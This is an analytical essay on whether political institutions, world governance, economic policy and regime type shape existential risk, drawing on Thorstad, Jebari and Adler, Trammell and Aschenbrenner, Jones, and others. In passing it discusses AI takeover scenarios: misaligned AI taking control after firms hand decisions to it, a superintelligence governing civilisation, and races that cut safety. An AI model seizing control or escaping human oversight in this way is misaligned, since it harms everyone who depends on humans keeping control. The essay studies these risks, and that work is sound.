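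Advanced AI is a more plausible example of a risk that could fall without government action. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity is exposed to them, from transition risks, which humanity faces once. Nuclear war is a state risk, but the arrival of superintelligence may be a transition risk. If most of this century's risk came from that transition, the annual risk would fall afterwards without any help from government.

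The remaining risks would also have to fall. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that the argument from AI may need. For example, aligned AI would have to be able to solve every other existential risk and keep it solved indefinitely. Bernard gives the whole argument a low credence, possibly below 1%. Splitting a prediction into 18 premises can make almost any prediction look improbable, though, and Bernard accepts that some of these premises may be unnecessary.

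The route through AI may also be more political than it looks, because a superintelligence that controlled civilisation would be a world government, even if no human ran it. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, some risk might persist unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. Thorstad describes this possibility as putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, though he leaves AI out of his paper because it raises too many questions to settle there.

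Thorstad is not much more hopeful about human government. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make a political system more patient, but he expects voters to reject one that is much more patient than they are. He also considers uniting humanity under leaders who would care about everyone's survival rather than one nation's. Because the largest countries contain a good share of the world's population, he calculates that unity would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to those leaders. Even if risk fell in the same proportion, from 20% to 1%, halving this century's risk would gain no more than about 8v if the period of peril lasted two centuries.

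### Would a world system of governance be enough?

Thorstad's calculation concerns how much leaders care about survival. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, reply that unity would reduce risk mainly by changing leaders' situation, so that they have less to fear from rival states.

They define a world system of governance as a set of global political institutions that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, have an authority to settle disputes that its members regard as legitimate, and make international cooperation much easier. It could be a union of sovereign states or a single world state with a monopoly on force. Jebari and Adler expect it to reduce extinction risk through three mechanisms:

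- Great powers would be less likely to fight. Jebari and Adler think that only a war between great powers is likely to involve enough nuclear or biological weapons to threaten extinction.
- Great powers would compete less for security in peacetime. They would have less reason to develop dangerous weapons in secret or to rush the development of AI.
- Countries would cooperate more. Global institutions could penalise those that leave others to pay for safety, and build enough trust for projects such as asteroid deflection, which could otherwise serve as weapons. Some of the $2.4 trillion that the world spent on its armed forces in 2023 could go to preventing other risks.

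These mechanisms are plausible, and they answer Thorstad's point about incentives. But the conclusion depends heavily on how a world system of governance is defined. A system that failed to reduce war or help countries cooperate would not count as one, so the hard question is whether any real institutions would meet the definition. Jebari and Adler also say that the size of the reduction is difficult to predict, yet the size matters a lot. In the table above, value differs a hundredfold between later hazard rates of 1% and 0.01%.

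The mechanisms also work better against some dangers than others. Jebari and Adler doubt that terrorist attacks could cause destruction on the scale of extinction, but many pessimists worry about small groups with engineered pathogens. Ending great-power rivalry would not stop such a group unless the new system could also find it. A careful laboratory with no foreign rivals could still build a misaligned superintelligence by mistake.

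### Why some theorists expect one

Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance is likely to emerge if humanity survives. Their reason is that writers in three major schools of international relations have predicted some version of it.

Realists think that states put their own security first because nobody else will protect them. After the Second World War, some realists concluded that nuclear weapons had made this arrangement untenable. Even a small state with such weapons could destroy a large one, so states might be safer under a common power, as Hobbes thought individuals were. (Daniel Deudney, a realist who shares this diagnosis, would rather divide control of the weapons than create a world state.)

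Liberals expect trade to make war too expensive. They think international institutions will survive because keeping them is easier than negotiating new ones. They also expect democracy to spread and democracies not to fight each other. Together, these would lead to something like the European Union on a global scale.

Constructivists emphasise the ideas that states have about themselves and one another. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argues that people and groups want recognition, which is others' acceptance that they have rights and a standing of their own. In his account, states begin as enemies that do not recognise each other. Those that cannot conquer each other eventually tire of trying and accept each other's sovereignty. They still fight limited wars, but the people who have to die in them push their governments to settle disputes peacefully. Peaceful states then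 need protection against any that turn aggressive, so they promise to defend each other. Because a sovereign state can break its promise, recognition is secure only once a world state can enforce it. Throughout this process, competition between states makes weapons more destructive and refusing recognition more damaging.

Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within "100–200(?) years", but adds that his argument does not depend on the figure. Jebari and Adler report his estimate as about 200 years, and another version of his article gives "within 100 years". These estimates are too imprecise to settle how long the perils will last, and the value of surviving them depends heavily on their duration.

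Agreement between three rival schools would be impressive if each had reached the prediction independently and most of its members accepted it. But Wendt borrows Deudney's account of how weapons make states obsolete, and argues that it cannot make a world state inevitable on its own. Fear of retaliation makes a nuclear stand-off bearable, and states that would all gain from a common power may not trust each other enough to create one. He also notes that liberals predict progress only if trade, institutions or democracy continue to develop. The constructivist Shannon (2005) objects in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that very little except death is beyond the power of human free will and social construction.

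One objection that Jebari and Adler consider is that the system might not last. This would be serious because the time of perils hypothesis requires a permanent fall in risk. If the system arrived after two dangerous centuries and collapsed five centuries later, returning the hazard rate to 20%, it would add only about 3v to the value of the future, compared with more than 600v if it kept the rate at 0.1% for good. They reply that Wendt, Deudney and liberals such as Francis Fukuyama all expect their preferred system to be stable. The theories are therefore consistent with the hypothesis, but they are untested because no such system has ever existed.

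Another objection is that the system might come too late. Jebari and Adler reply that global institutions have multiplied over the past fifty years and that trade grew from about 25% of world GDP in 1972 to 63% in 2022. They expect the system to arrive within centuries rather than millennia if these trends continue. But trade can grow without governments giving up control of their armies, the step that matters most for preventing war.

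The realist John Mearsheimer denies that states will take this step peacefully. He argues that international institutions reflect the interests of powerful states, and that oceans prevent any one country from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by noting that satellites, drones, nuclear-powered fleets and cyberweapons extend a country's reach. They leave his argument about institutions to liberal theorists, although it casts more doubt on any peaceful route.

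They claim only that humanity would probably survive the centuries, and perhaps the millennia, after the perils, and don't claim to have shown that it could last a billion years. A hazard rate of 1% per century would fit this claim, since it implies an average survival of about ten thousand years, but it would not make halving today's risk astronomically valuable.

### Does the prediction leave anything to choose?

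If a world state is inevitable, today's institutions do not determine whether it comes. Wendt says that even an Axis victory in the Second World War would only have delayed it. Either the conquered peoples would have revolted and restarted the process, or their rulers would have come to recognise them as equals. On this view, the differences between present regimes eventually stop mattering, as the durability claim says. But humanity still has to survive until then, and Wendt accepts that a plague or an ecological collapse could prevent the outcome. His mechanism may even add to the danger, because it relies on war becoming more destructive, and he suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war could help to unite the world.

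The timing of the world state's arrival would also remain open, since Wendt thinks human agency affects how quickly the process moves. Suppose the hazard rate is 20% until the world state arrives and 0.1% afterwards. Arrival after one century rather than two would raise the value of the future from 641v to 800v, about twice the gain from halving this century's risk. An institution that brought the world state forward by a century would therefore greatly affect the long-run future, even if it disappeared once the world state replaced it.

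If a world system of governance is likely but not inevitable, present choices could also affect whether it emerges. This claim is more plausible than inevitability and gives institutions a larger role. Greater confidence that such a system will emerge makes it more valuable to survive until then, but it also implies that today's institutions have less influence over whether it does. Jebari and Adler take no position on which form of world governance will emerge or how, so their argument gives a reason to protect humanity in the meantime but doesn't show which reforms would end the perils.

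## What do formal models say policy does to the risk?

Thorstad takes the hazard rate as given and works out its implications. Economists have built models in which the rate depends on choices, such as how fast technology advances, how much wealth people give up for safety, and how hard developers race one another. Most of these models replace government with a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs costs and benefits and whom everyone obeys. The planner doesn't face elections, foreign rivals or ministries that ignore instructions. The models therefore show what good policy could achieve, and institutions matter because real governments differ from the planner.

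### Does faster progress mean less danger?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the latest version of a paper that Aschenbrenner first drafted in 2019. All versions share a formula for the chance that humanity never destroys itself:

P(survival) = exp(−∫ hazard dt)

The integral of the hazard rate over all future time is called cumulative risk. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, after which it is safe. If the stage lasts 100 years, cumulative risk is 0.1 and the chance of survival is exp(−0.1), or 90.5%. If faster progress shortens the stage to 50 years, cumulative risk falls to 0.05 and the chance of survival rises to exp(−0.05), or 95.1%.

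The example assumes that the danger is a state risk, like nuclear war, rather than a transition risk, and that the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. If it never did, catastrophe would come eventually at any speed. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024, December version) say that slowing down for the sake of long-term survival is misguided when the danger is a state risk. In their simplest model, which has no policy, speeding up either lowers cumulative risk or leaves it infinite.

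Stopping altogether would be worse, because the hazard rate would then never fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might fall at first, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear stand-offs and biotechnological dangers again, and after enough repeats one would presumably end in disaster.

Speed affects transition risks differently. If each new experiment carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, doing the experiments sooner does not change the total risk. If running several at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, going faster increases the risk. If all risk were transition risk, stopping the experiments would be the safest choice.

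The 2025 version combines the two types of risk to find the rate of progress that minimizes cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high. The table uses illustrative numbers to show why there can be a best speed. It assumes a state risk of 0.08% a year, and a transition risk that is 0.02% a year at normal speed and rises with the square of the speed.

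| Speed of progress | Hazard per year | Years in danger | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.085% | 200 | 84.4% |
| Normal | 0.10% | 100 | 90.5% |
| Double | 0.16% | 50 | 92.3% |
| Four times | 0.40% | 25 | 90.5% |
| Ten times | 2.08% | 10 | 81.2% |

Doubling the speed helps, but going ten times as fast is worse than going at half speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, quotes a passage in which they allow for this possibility, but still concludes that risk is something to outrun and that leaders should steer rather than brake. That advice is right only below the best speed, because above it braking makes people safer. The paper does not establish whether the world is above or below that speed.

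This claim is weaker than the earlier ones. In 2019, Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth during the dangerous period improves the odds of long-run survival, provided the danger does not rise too steeply with the size of the economy. The 2024 version added the simple model without policy and a separate treatment of transition risk, and concluded that acceleration typically lowers cumulative risk. The 2025 abstract claims only that there is no trade-off between consumption and survival below the risk-minimising rate.

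### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it can because "safety is a luxury". As people get richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and staying alive more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety".

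In the 2024 model, technology sets the most that people could consume, A. The planner chooses the share they do consume, x, and the rest goes on safety, through bans on risky production methods or spending on things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving the share of potential income consumed cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology, and so its potential income, could spend all the extra income on safety and halve its hazard rate without consuming less.

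Whether the planner wants to do this depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. The simulation sets γ at 1.5. If C is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is barely worth living, utility is then 2 × (1 − 1/√C). Raising C from 4 to 16 increases utility from 1 to 1.5, and quadrupling C again increases it only to 1.75. Utility can never exceed 2, so once consumption is high, the planner would gain little by raising it further and lose far more from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that humanity has a chance of long-run survival in this model only if γ is greater than 1, and cite evidence that it is.

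The hazard rate rises and then falls. Early on, people are poor and the planner accepts every risky technology as it arrives. Later the planner starts to cut x, and the hazard rate declines for good. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and have used the same reasoning to explain why pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. This pattern gives an economic reason to believe in a time of perils.

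The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around the middle of this century. The chance of survival from today onwards is about 65%.

Almost all of that depends on policy. If nobody ever gave up consumption for safety, the hazard rate would keep growing by 2% a year. The chance of surviving the next two centuries would be about 7%, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. By comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The comparison is uneven because every government does something about danger, but policy has a larger effect on survival in the model than faster growth does.

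In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a permanent rise in wealth affects safety policy in much the same way as a proportional cut in the planner's discount rate, the rate at which the planner values benefits less the later they arrive. An institution that made governments more patient could therefore partly substitute for growth.

### How badly does policy have to fail?

The hazard rate falls even if the planner discounts future well-being at 2% a year, which gives well-being a century from now only about 14% of the weight of well-being today. This makes the argument attractive, because it doesn't rely on voters or leaders who care about the distant future.

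The planner must know how the danger responds to spending, decide for the whole world, and have everyone comply. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post in which Aschenbrenner presented his first draft, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that treating safety policy as a single global decision assumes away nearly all of the problem. A world that decided this way would have no nuclear arsenals, because humanity as a whole gains nothing from being able to bomb itself. The objection also applies to the later versions, since they too have only one planner.

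In a working-paper version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) allow that faster progress can increase risk if policy failures are "sufficiently extreme". Whether it does depends more on what makes policy improve than on whether a government is disastrously bad.

Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and grows in proportion to technology until governments agree on a treaty that removes the hazard. In one case, the treaty takes 50 years to negotiate, however fast technology advances. In the other, governments agree to it once technology reaches about 2.7 times its present level, because by then they are rich or frightened enough. The table gives the chance of surviving until the treaty.

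| When the treaty arrives | Technology grows 2% a year | Technology grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 years | 91.8% | 85.2% |
| When technology is 2.7 times as advanced | 91.8% | 95.8% |

Faster growth nearly doubles the chance of catastrophe in the first case and halves it in the second. The governments in the first case do solve the problem, but faster growth doesn't speed up their diplomacy. If courts, treaties and regulators improve mainly through slow learning and negotiation, slowing technology gives them time to catch up.

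Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example. Safety policy again improves on a fixed schedule, and the factor it contributes to the hazard rate falls as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the same policy improves too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite, and the chance of survival is zero.

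They add that their argument does not count against regulating dangerous technologies, because growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. 2PM describes this as growth that "builds its own seatbelts", although in the model a planner sets the regulation.

The role of policy is even clearer in the original model, Aschenbrenner (2019), which divides the economy into a sector that makes consumer goods and one that makes safety, each with its own workers and scientists. The hazard rate is proportional to C^ε / H^β, where C is total consumption and H is total safety output. The scale effect, ε − β, determines how the hazard rate changes when C and H grow in proportion. If ε is 1.2 and β is 1, a tenfold increase in both makes the hazard rate about 1.6 times as high.

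Aschenbrenner compares two ways of running this economy. Under a "rule of thumb", a fixed share of people always works on safety. With any positive scale effect, the hazard rate then grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. If a planner can move people into safety as the economy grows, and the scale effect is moderate, the hazard rate eventually falls and humanity may survive. The technology is identical in both cases, so the difference in survival comes entirely from whether policy adapts. If the scale effect is very large, even the planner may be unable to prevent catastrophe, in which case the influence claim would be true.

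Nobody knows how large the scale effect is, and it may vary. Safety technology might be weak today and powerful later, or people might switch to goods that are less dangerous to produce. An estimate from today's economy could then wrongly imply that catastrophe is inevitable. The later versions of the paper drop the two sectors, but their results still depend on safety measures remaining effective at technology levels that nobody has seen. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the 2024 model resolves his objection. However, the time of perils in that model still depends on a policy response that is assumed rather than explained.

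The models also leave out political catastrophes. Aschenbrenner mentions the irreversible spread of global authoritarianism but excludes it because he is studying disasters that kill most people or reduce their well-being to roughly zero. Under this definition, a planner who prevented those disasters by imposing permanent tyranny would have succeeded completely, as long as the subjects' lives were worth living.

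### How much risk, and how much spending?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studies a choice that may come only once, whether to adopt advanced AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the outset. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), slides summarising his work, Jones reports that the acceptable risk depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), where each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, people should accept a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2 or 3, they should accept 2% at most.

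Jones wonders in passing whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people. If they are, it matters a lot who decides. A founder with logarithmic utility would accept a 20% risk of extinction, while most other people would refuse a 2% risk, and neither need be mistaken about the technology. An institution that gave the public a say could therefore change the decision without any new evidence about the danger.

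The tolerable risk rises again if AI would also cure diseases. If it halved mortality rates, even someone with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of around 25%, because dying of cancer and dying from AI are equally bad for that person. Jones finds that this remains true even if the discount rate falls to zero. But the equivalence holds only for people alive now. Unlike cancer, extinction would prevent future generations from existing, which for Bostrom is most of what makes it bad.

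Jones also asks how much to spend on making AI safer. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year. He points out that during Covid-19 the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Willingness to pay is not enough to justify spending, because the money might achieve nothing. If s is the best share of income to spend, Jones shows that

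s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With deliberately low figures of 0.1 for effectiveness, 0.1% for risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the best share is just under 1.8%.

Since none of these quantities is well known, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The risk without any safety spending was between 0 and 2%, the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the danger lasted 5 to 20 years. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%, when the risk was small or spending could do little to reduce it. The average rises to 18.4% if people care modestly about future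 generations, and to 20.7% if they are selfish but the risk is between 0 and 10%.

The 8% average therefore includes a third of cases in which the right amount to spend is nothing. The right amount depends on whether safety spending works, and Jones ends by asking what evidence there is on that. He also leaves open the political questions of how to make AI laboratories take account of the risk they impose on others, whether to tax AI chips to pay for safety research, and how competition between developers changes the answer. The 8% is what a selfish but well-organised society should spend, not a forecast of what any government will do.

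Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion than Jones. They compare a future in which AI makes people extremely rich with several in which a misaligned AI takes over, including some in which extinction comes long after the takeover. With realistic risk aversion, the planner in their model would pay large amounts to prevent extinction, and might give up transformative AI altogether if the risk could not be eliminated. The planner accepts the risk only if the benefits of consumption have no upper limit, and even then would pay a large amount for safety.

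Growiec and Prettner's account of how a takeover might happen shows how little this planner resembles the actual economy. Handing decisions to AI cuts a firm's costs, and competition may force even reluctant firms to do it. They expect the handover to be irreversible. A planner could prevent it by refusing to develop the technology, but no single firm can, and one that tried might lose its customers. If their assumptions hold, their result is strong evidence about what would be worth doing, but little evidence about whether anyone could do it.

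### Why firms move too fast

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman drop the assumption that a planner is in charge and study how quickly firms in different sectors should adopt a productive technology that might turn out to be harmful. Waiting is valuable because society learns about the danger over time, and a sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to go back. The best policy is usually to adopt slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs.

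Private firms adopt risky technology too fast because they don't bear all of the damage. Suppose adopting a year early would earn a firm $10 million but carry a 5% chance of causing $400 million of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so the firm should wait. But if the firm would pay for only a quarter of the harm, its expected cost is $5 million, so it goes ahead, even if it knows exactly how dangerous the technology is.

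Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster, if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. This is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion, though it sounds like the opposite, because inventing a technology is different from using it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner also restricts use more severely as technology advances. The two papers differ in who decides how much a technology is used. If firms decide, they don't restrict use unless a government makes them.

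A uniform rule for all sectors would help, but Acemoglu and Lensman show that it is generally not enough, because the damage differs from sector to sector. A regulator would have to tell dangerous uses from harmless ones, which takes expertise, data and legal authority. Acemoglu and Lensman's model concerns ordinary damage rather than extinction. The case for regulation would be stronger for an existential catastrophe, because no court could make a firm pay for one afterwards.

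### What makes a race dangerous?

Competition is worse if whoever finishes first wins everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models this case as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner's AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

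Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the rival can overtake only by going below s − 0.2. Overtaking is then worth almost s − 0.2 to the rival, while staying behind is worth 0.5 × s. The rival will overtake whenever s is above 0.4, so the leader will go no higher, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity were 0.25, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

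The leader in this example would be more cautious if the rival could not exploit that caution. The race is dangerous because the lead is small and the enmity is strong.

The next table gives the model's average chance of disaster when skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It covers three cases: teams know nobody's skill, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's.

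| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know own skill | Know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely. With more teams, the leader is likely to have a close rival, and each team has less chance of winning by being cautious. The risk also depends on how much skill matters. If skill ranged from 0 to 4, the chance of disaster with two bitter enemies who know each other's skill would fall from 67% to 23%, because one team would often be too far ahead to catch.

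Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising conclusion is that knowledge adds to the danger. The table supports this when the comparison is with complete ignorance, because a team that has no idea whether it is ahead or behind can't tell when cutting a corner would win the race. But real developers know something about their own progress, and once teams know that much, learning about rivals can help. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, it lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%, since a team that can see it has a comfortable lead can be careful and still win. So the model gives no general reason to keep progress secret.

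Institutions could change almost every quantity in this model. A merger or a joint international project would reduce the number of teams, and an agreement to share the benefits would reduce enmity. A regulator that enforced a minimum safety level of 0.9 on every team would cap the chance of disaster at 10%, however great the enmity. But a team outside the regulator's reach could cut its own safety and win. A national rule might then let the least careful country win, so the international order may matter more here than the quality of any one government.

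The model is too simple for its percentages to guide policy. In it, teams choose their safety level once, can't copy each other's precautions, and know how dangerous their choices are. If careful engineering also made AI more useful, as it might, teams would have less reason to skimp on it. The model also leaves out what the winner does with its power. A single merged project might be safer and still leave too few people in control.

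### Where the models stop

None of these models has a variable for regime type or state capacity. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations, the share of income given up for safety has the same effect whether a parliament votes for it or a dictator orders it. If Jones's 8% of GDP went to political patronage instead of excellent research, the difference would appear only as a lower value for effectiveness, which someone would have to estimate.

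Given these models, a defender of the influence claim has to believe either that safety measures hardly work, or that they work but all feasible governments would use them about equally well or badly. The models give conditions under which the first would be true, such as when Aschenbrenner's scale effect is too large or Jones's best spending is zero. They cannot test the second, because they assume a planner who always chooses the best policy. They therefore don't show how democracies, autocracies or rival states behave when prevention is expensive and the disaster may never come.

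## Do democracies guard against catastrophe better than other regimes?

Unlike the planner in the economists' models, real rulers mostly choose policies that keep them in power, and they need different people's support in different regimes. The influence claim is false if some regimes give rulers much stronger reasons to prevent a catastrophe or make them much more likely to foresee one.

### Why voters might be the problem

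Porter and Gibbons think three weaknesses make democracies bad at dealing with existential risk, one of which is voter ignorance. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen who spends months learning about biosecurity gets almost nothing in return. Most people sensibly don't bother, and decades of research have found that typical voters don't know basic facts about how their government works or what its politicians stand for. Politicians who want their votes then have a reason to adopt their mistaken views.

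Voters also have little reason to think carefully about what they do know. Holding a false political belief does them almost no personal harm, while giving it up may lose them friends. The remaining weakness is short-termism, because politicians want re-election and often depend financially on organisations that want them to concentrate on the near future.

Porter and Gibbons think these weaknesses matter because most existential risks are remote, improbable or complicated. One of their examples is an exploding star, which has about a one in a billion chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. But natural threats are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, so voters who ignored exploding stars would lose very little. Complexity is a more serious problem, because few voters can judge whether an AI company's safety claims are true.

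According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters choose independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right. If each of 1,001 voters has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two policies, the majority will choose it about 99.9% of the time. But if each has a 45% chance, the majority will choose it less than 0.1% of the time. Porter and Gibbons doubt that most voters are more likely than not to be right about existential risk. Voters could follow a better-informed source, such as a newspaper or party they trust, but finding out which sources to trust takes effort, and many voters choose sources they enjoy or already agree with.

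Porter and Gibbons also point out that policies on existential risk are rarely on the ballot, which weakens their own argument a little. If the public has no opinion on how to screen orders for synthetic DNA, officials can follow expert advice without losing votes. The danger then is that nobody in government pays attention, not that voters demand the wrong policy.

Porter and Gibbons start from John Rawls's theory of justice, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be or which generation they will belong to. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political rights, including one vote each. Porter and Gibbons reply that anyone who might live in a later century would want earlier generations to have kept existential risk low. They conclude only that, because nobody knows which system does this best, the people choosing have some reason not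 to make democracy a requirement of justice.

Porter and Gibbons argue that democracy is so badly flawed that we have reason to hesitate before favoring it over alternatives we know little about, though those may be worse. They would let societies experiment with systems such as epistocracy, which gives more power to better-informed people, or lottocracy, which chooses lawmakers at random. They would require any such system to protect liberty of conscience and other basic rights, so they are not defending existing autocracies.

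Democracy may not *always* minimise existential risk, because hardly any system is best in every circumstance. But the possibility that an untried system would be better than both democracy and autocracy is little help to someone deciding whether to defend an existing democracy against a would-be autocrat. Experiments with such systems are also risky, because people who gain power by passing an examination might refuse to give it up if the experiment fails. Trying the idea in a city, or in one chamber of a parliament, would avoid most of this danger.

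### Why rulers with many supporters might protect them

Selectorate theory gives a reason to expect democracies to do better. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. The coalition might be a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship, while in a democracy it is usually millions of voters. A ruler can reward the coalition with private benefits, such as cash and government contracts, or with public goods, which everyone enjoys. Private benefits become more expensive as the coalition grows, because the ruler has to pay each member separately.

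Suppose a ruler could spend $1 billion on a system for detecting new pathogens that would lower everyone's chance of dying by 0.01 percentage points. If people again value a statistical life at $10 million, the system is worth $1,000 to each of them. The table compares building the system with dividing the money among the ruler's coalition.

| People whose support the ruler needs | Cash for each | Value of the detection system to each |
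|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 million | $100 | $1,000 |

Even a leader who doesn't care about public health does better by building a public health system if he needs the support of 10 million people in a democracy, whereas a dictator who needs only a thousand supporters does better by paying them.

The theory applies less well to extinction than to ordinary disasters. Generals can buy food in a famine and leave a flooded city, so they may gain nothing from preventing either. They can't escape an event that kills everyone, so they have a personal reason to prevent it. In the example, though, the system is worth only $1,000 to a general, who would still prefer the $1 million.

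A democratic leader's advantage depends on supporters noticing what they have received. Ten million voters may know whether they each got $100, but most will never learn that their risk of death fell by one part in ten thousand, so Porter and Gibbons's point about ignorance applies here. Even the largest winning coalition leaves out foreigners and people not yet born, who would lose most from an existential catastrophe. The theory predicts that democracies will spend more on prevention than dictatorships, but not that they will spend enough.

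### Can a government learn from a mistake it does not survive?

Another argument for democracy requires voters only to notice when something has gone wrong, not to foresee it. A free press can report a failure that officials want to hide, courts can stop a policy, and an election can remove the people responsible without a civil war. An autocrat may not hear about the failure, because subordinates who deliver bad news risk their careers or their lives.

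Journalists can investigate a democracy's mistakes, and voters can remove the government responsible. This process works well when people survive the mistake, but it is useless if the first mistake kills everyone, as the release of an extinction-level pathogen would.

But a catastrophe may follow smaller accidents that give warning. Suppose one in ten serious accidents with some technology would be final and the rest survivable. A government that fixes the problem after its first warning faces a 10% chance of catastrophe, while one that acts only after its fifth faces a 41% chance, so learning quickly greatly reduces the risk. If nine in ten accidents would be final, however, the chance is 90% for the quick learner and over 99.9% for the slow one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious failure with superintelligence to be final, and if they are right, neither government is likely to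 get a warning.

So the value of error correction depends on the technology as well as the regime. Nuclear weapons and pathogens can both cause disasters short of extinction, and AI might too, if systems too weak to take over already cause visible harm. Even then, people who have survived several near misses may draw the wrong lesson and conclude that the danger is exaggerated.

Governments may also wait to prepare until a disaster has already done great harm. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, quote an expert with government advisory roles who spoke in late 2019, a few months before Covid-19 spread around the world. The expert said that the United States had changed how it thought about threats only after September 11th, and feared that the world would likewise prepare for pandemics only after one had happened.

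### Democracy has several parts

Liberal democracies usually combine elections, free speech and limits on the police, but these features affect existential risk differently. The table gives some plausible effects of each.

| Feature | How it could lower the risk | How it could raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive elections | Voters can remove a reckless leader | Leaders prefer results that arrive before the next vote |
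| Responsiveness to public opinion | It restrains leaders who are keener on war than the public | It restrains leaders who are more cautious than the public |
| Free speech and open science | Critics can expose a danger that officials ignore | Researchers can publish information that helps someone make a weapon |
| Privacy and limits on the police | A would-be tyrant has less power over opponents | A small group can plan an attack with less chance of discovery |
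| Concern for people outside the country | Governments find it easier to cooperate | Governments may spend on foreign causes that do little for safety |

Making a country "more democratic" could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which feature changes. Making a government more responsive to voters might raise the risk if the voters want a war, but lower it if the generals want one and the voters don't. A government can also restrict a dangerous use of a freedom without abandoning the freedom. For example, it could ban publishing instructions for making a pathogen and still protect criticism of its pandemic plan.

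These tensions also affect AI. *Safeguarding liberal democracy*, a short profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that science is less closely tied to the military in liberal democracies than in authoritarian states. Civilian researchers might therefore put more weight on safety. But an authoritarian government faces less commercial pressure, and may be better able to shut down a dangerous project than a liberal government that works with private companies.

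80,000 Hours still thinks that strengthening liberal democracy is more likely than not to improve the long-run future, partly because a government accountable to the public has more reason to protect the public. That is a reasonable bet, but it depends on the authoritarian government not using its greater control to build the dangerous project itself, and a ruler with the power to stop a laboratory may not want to use it.

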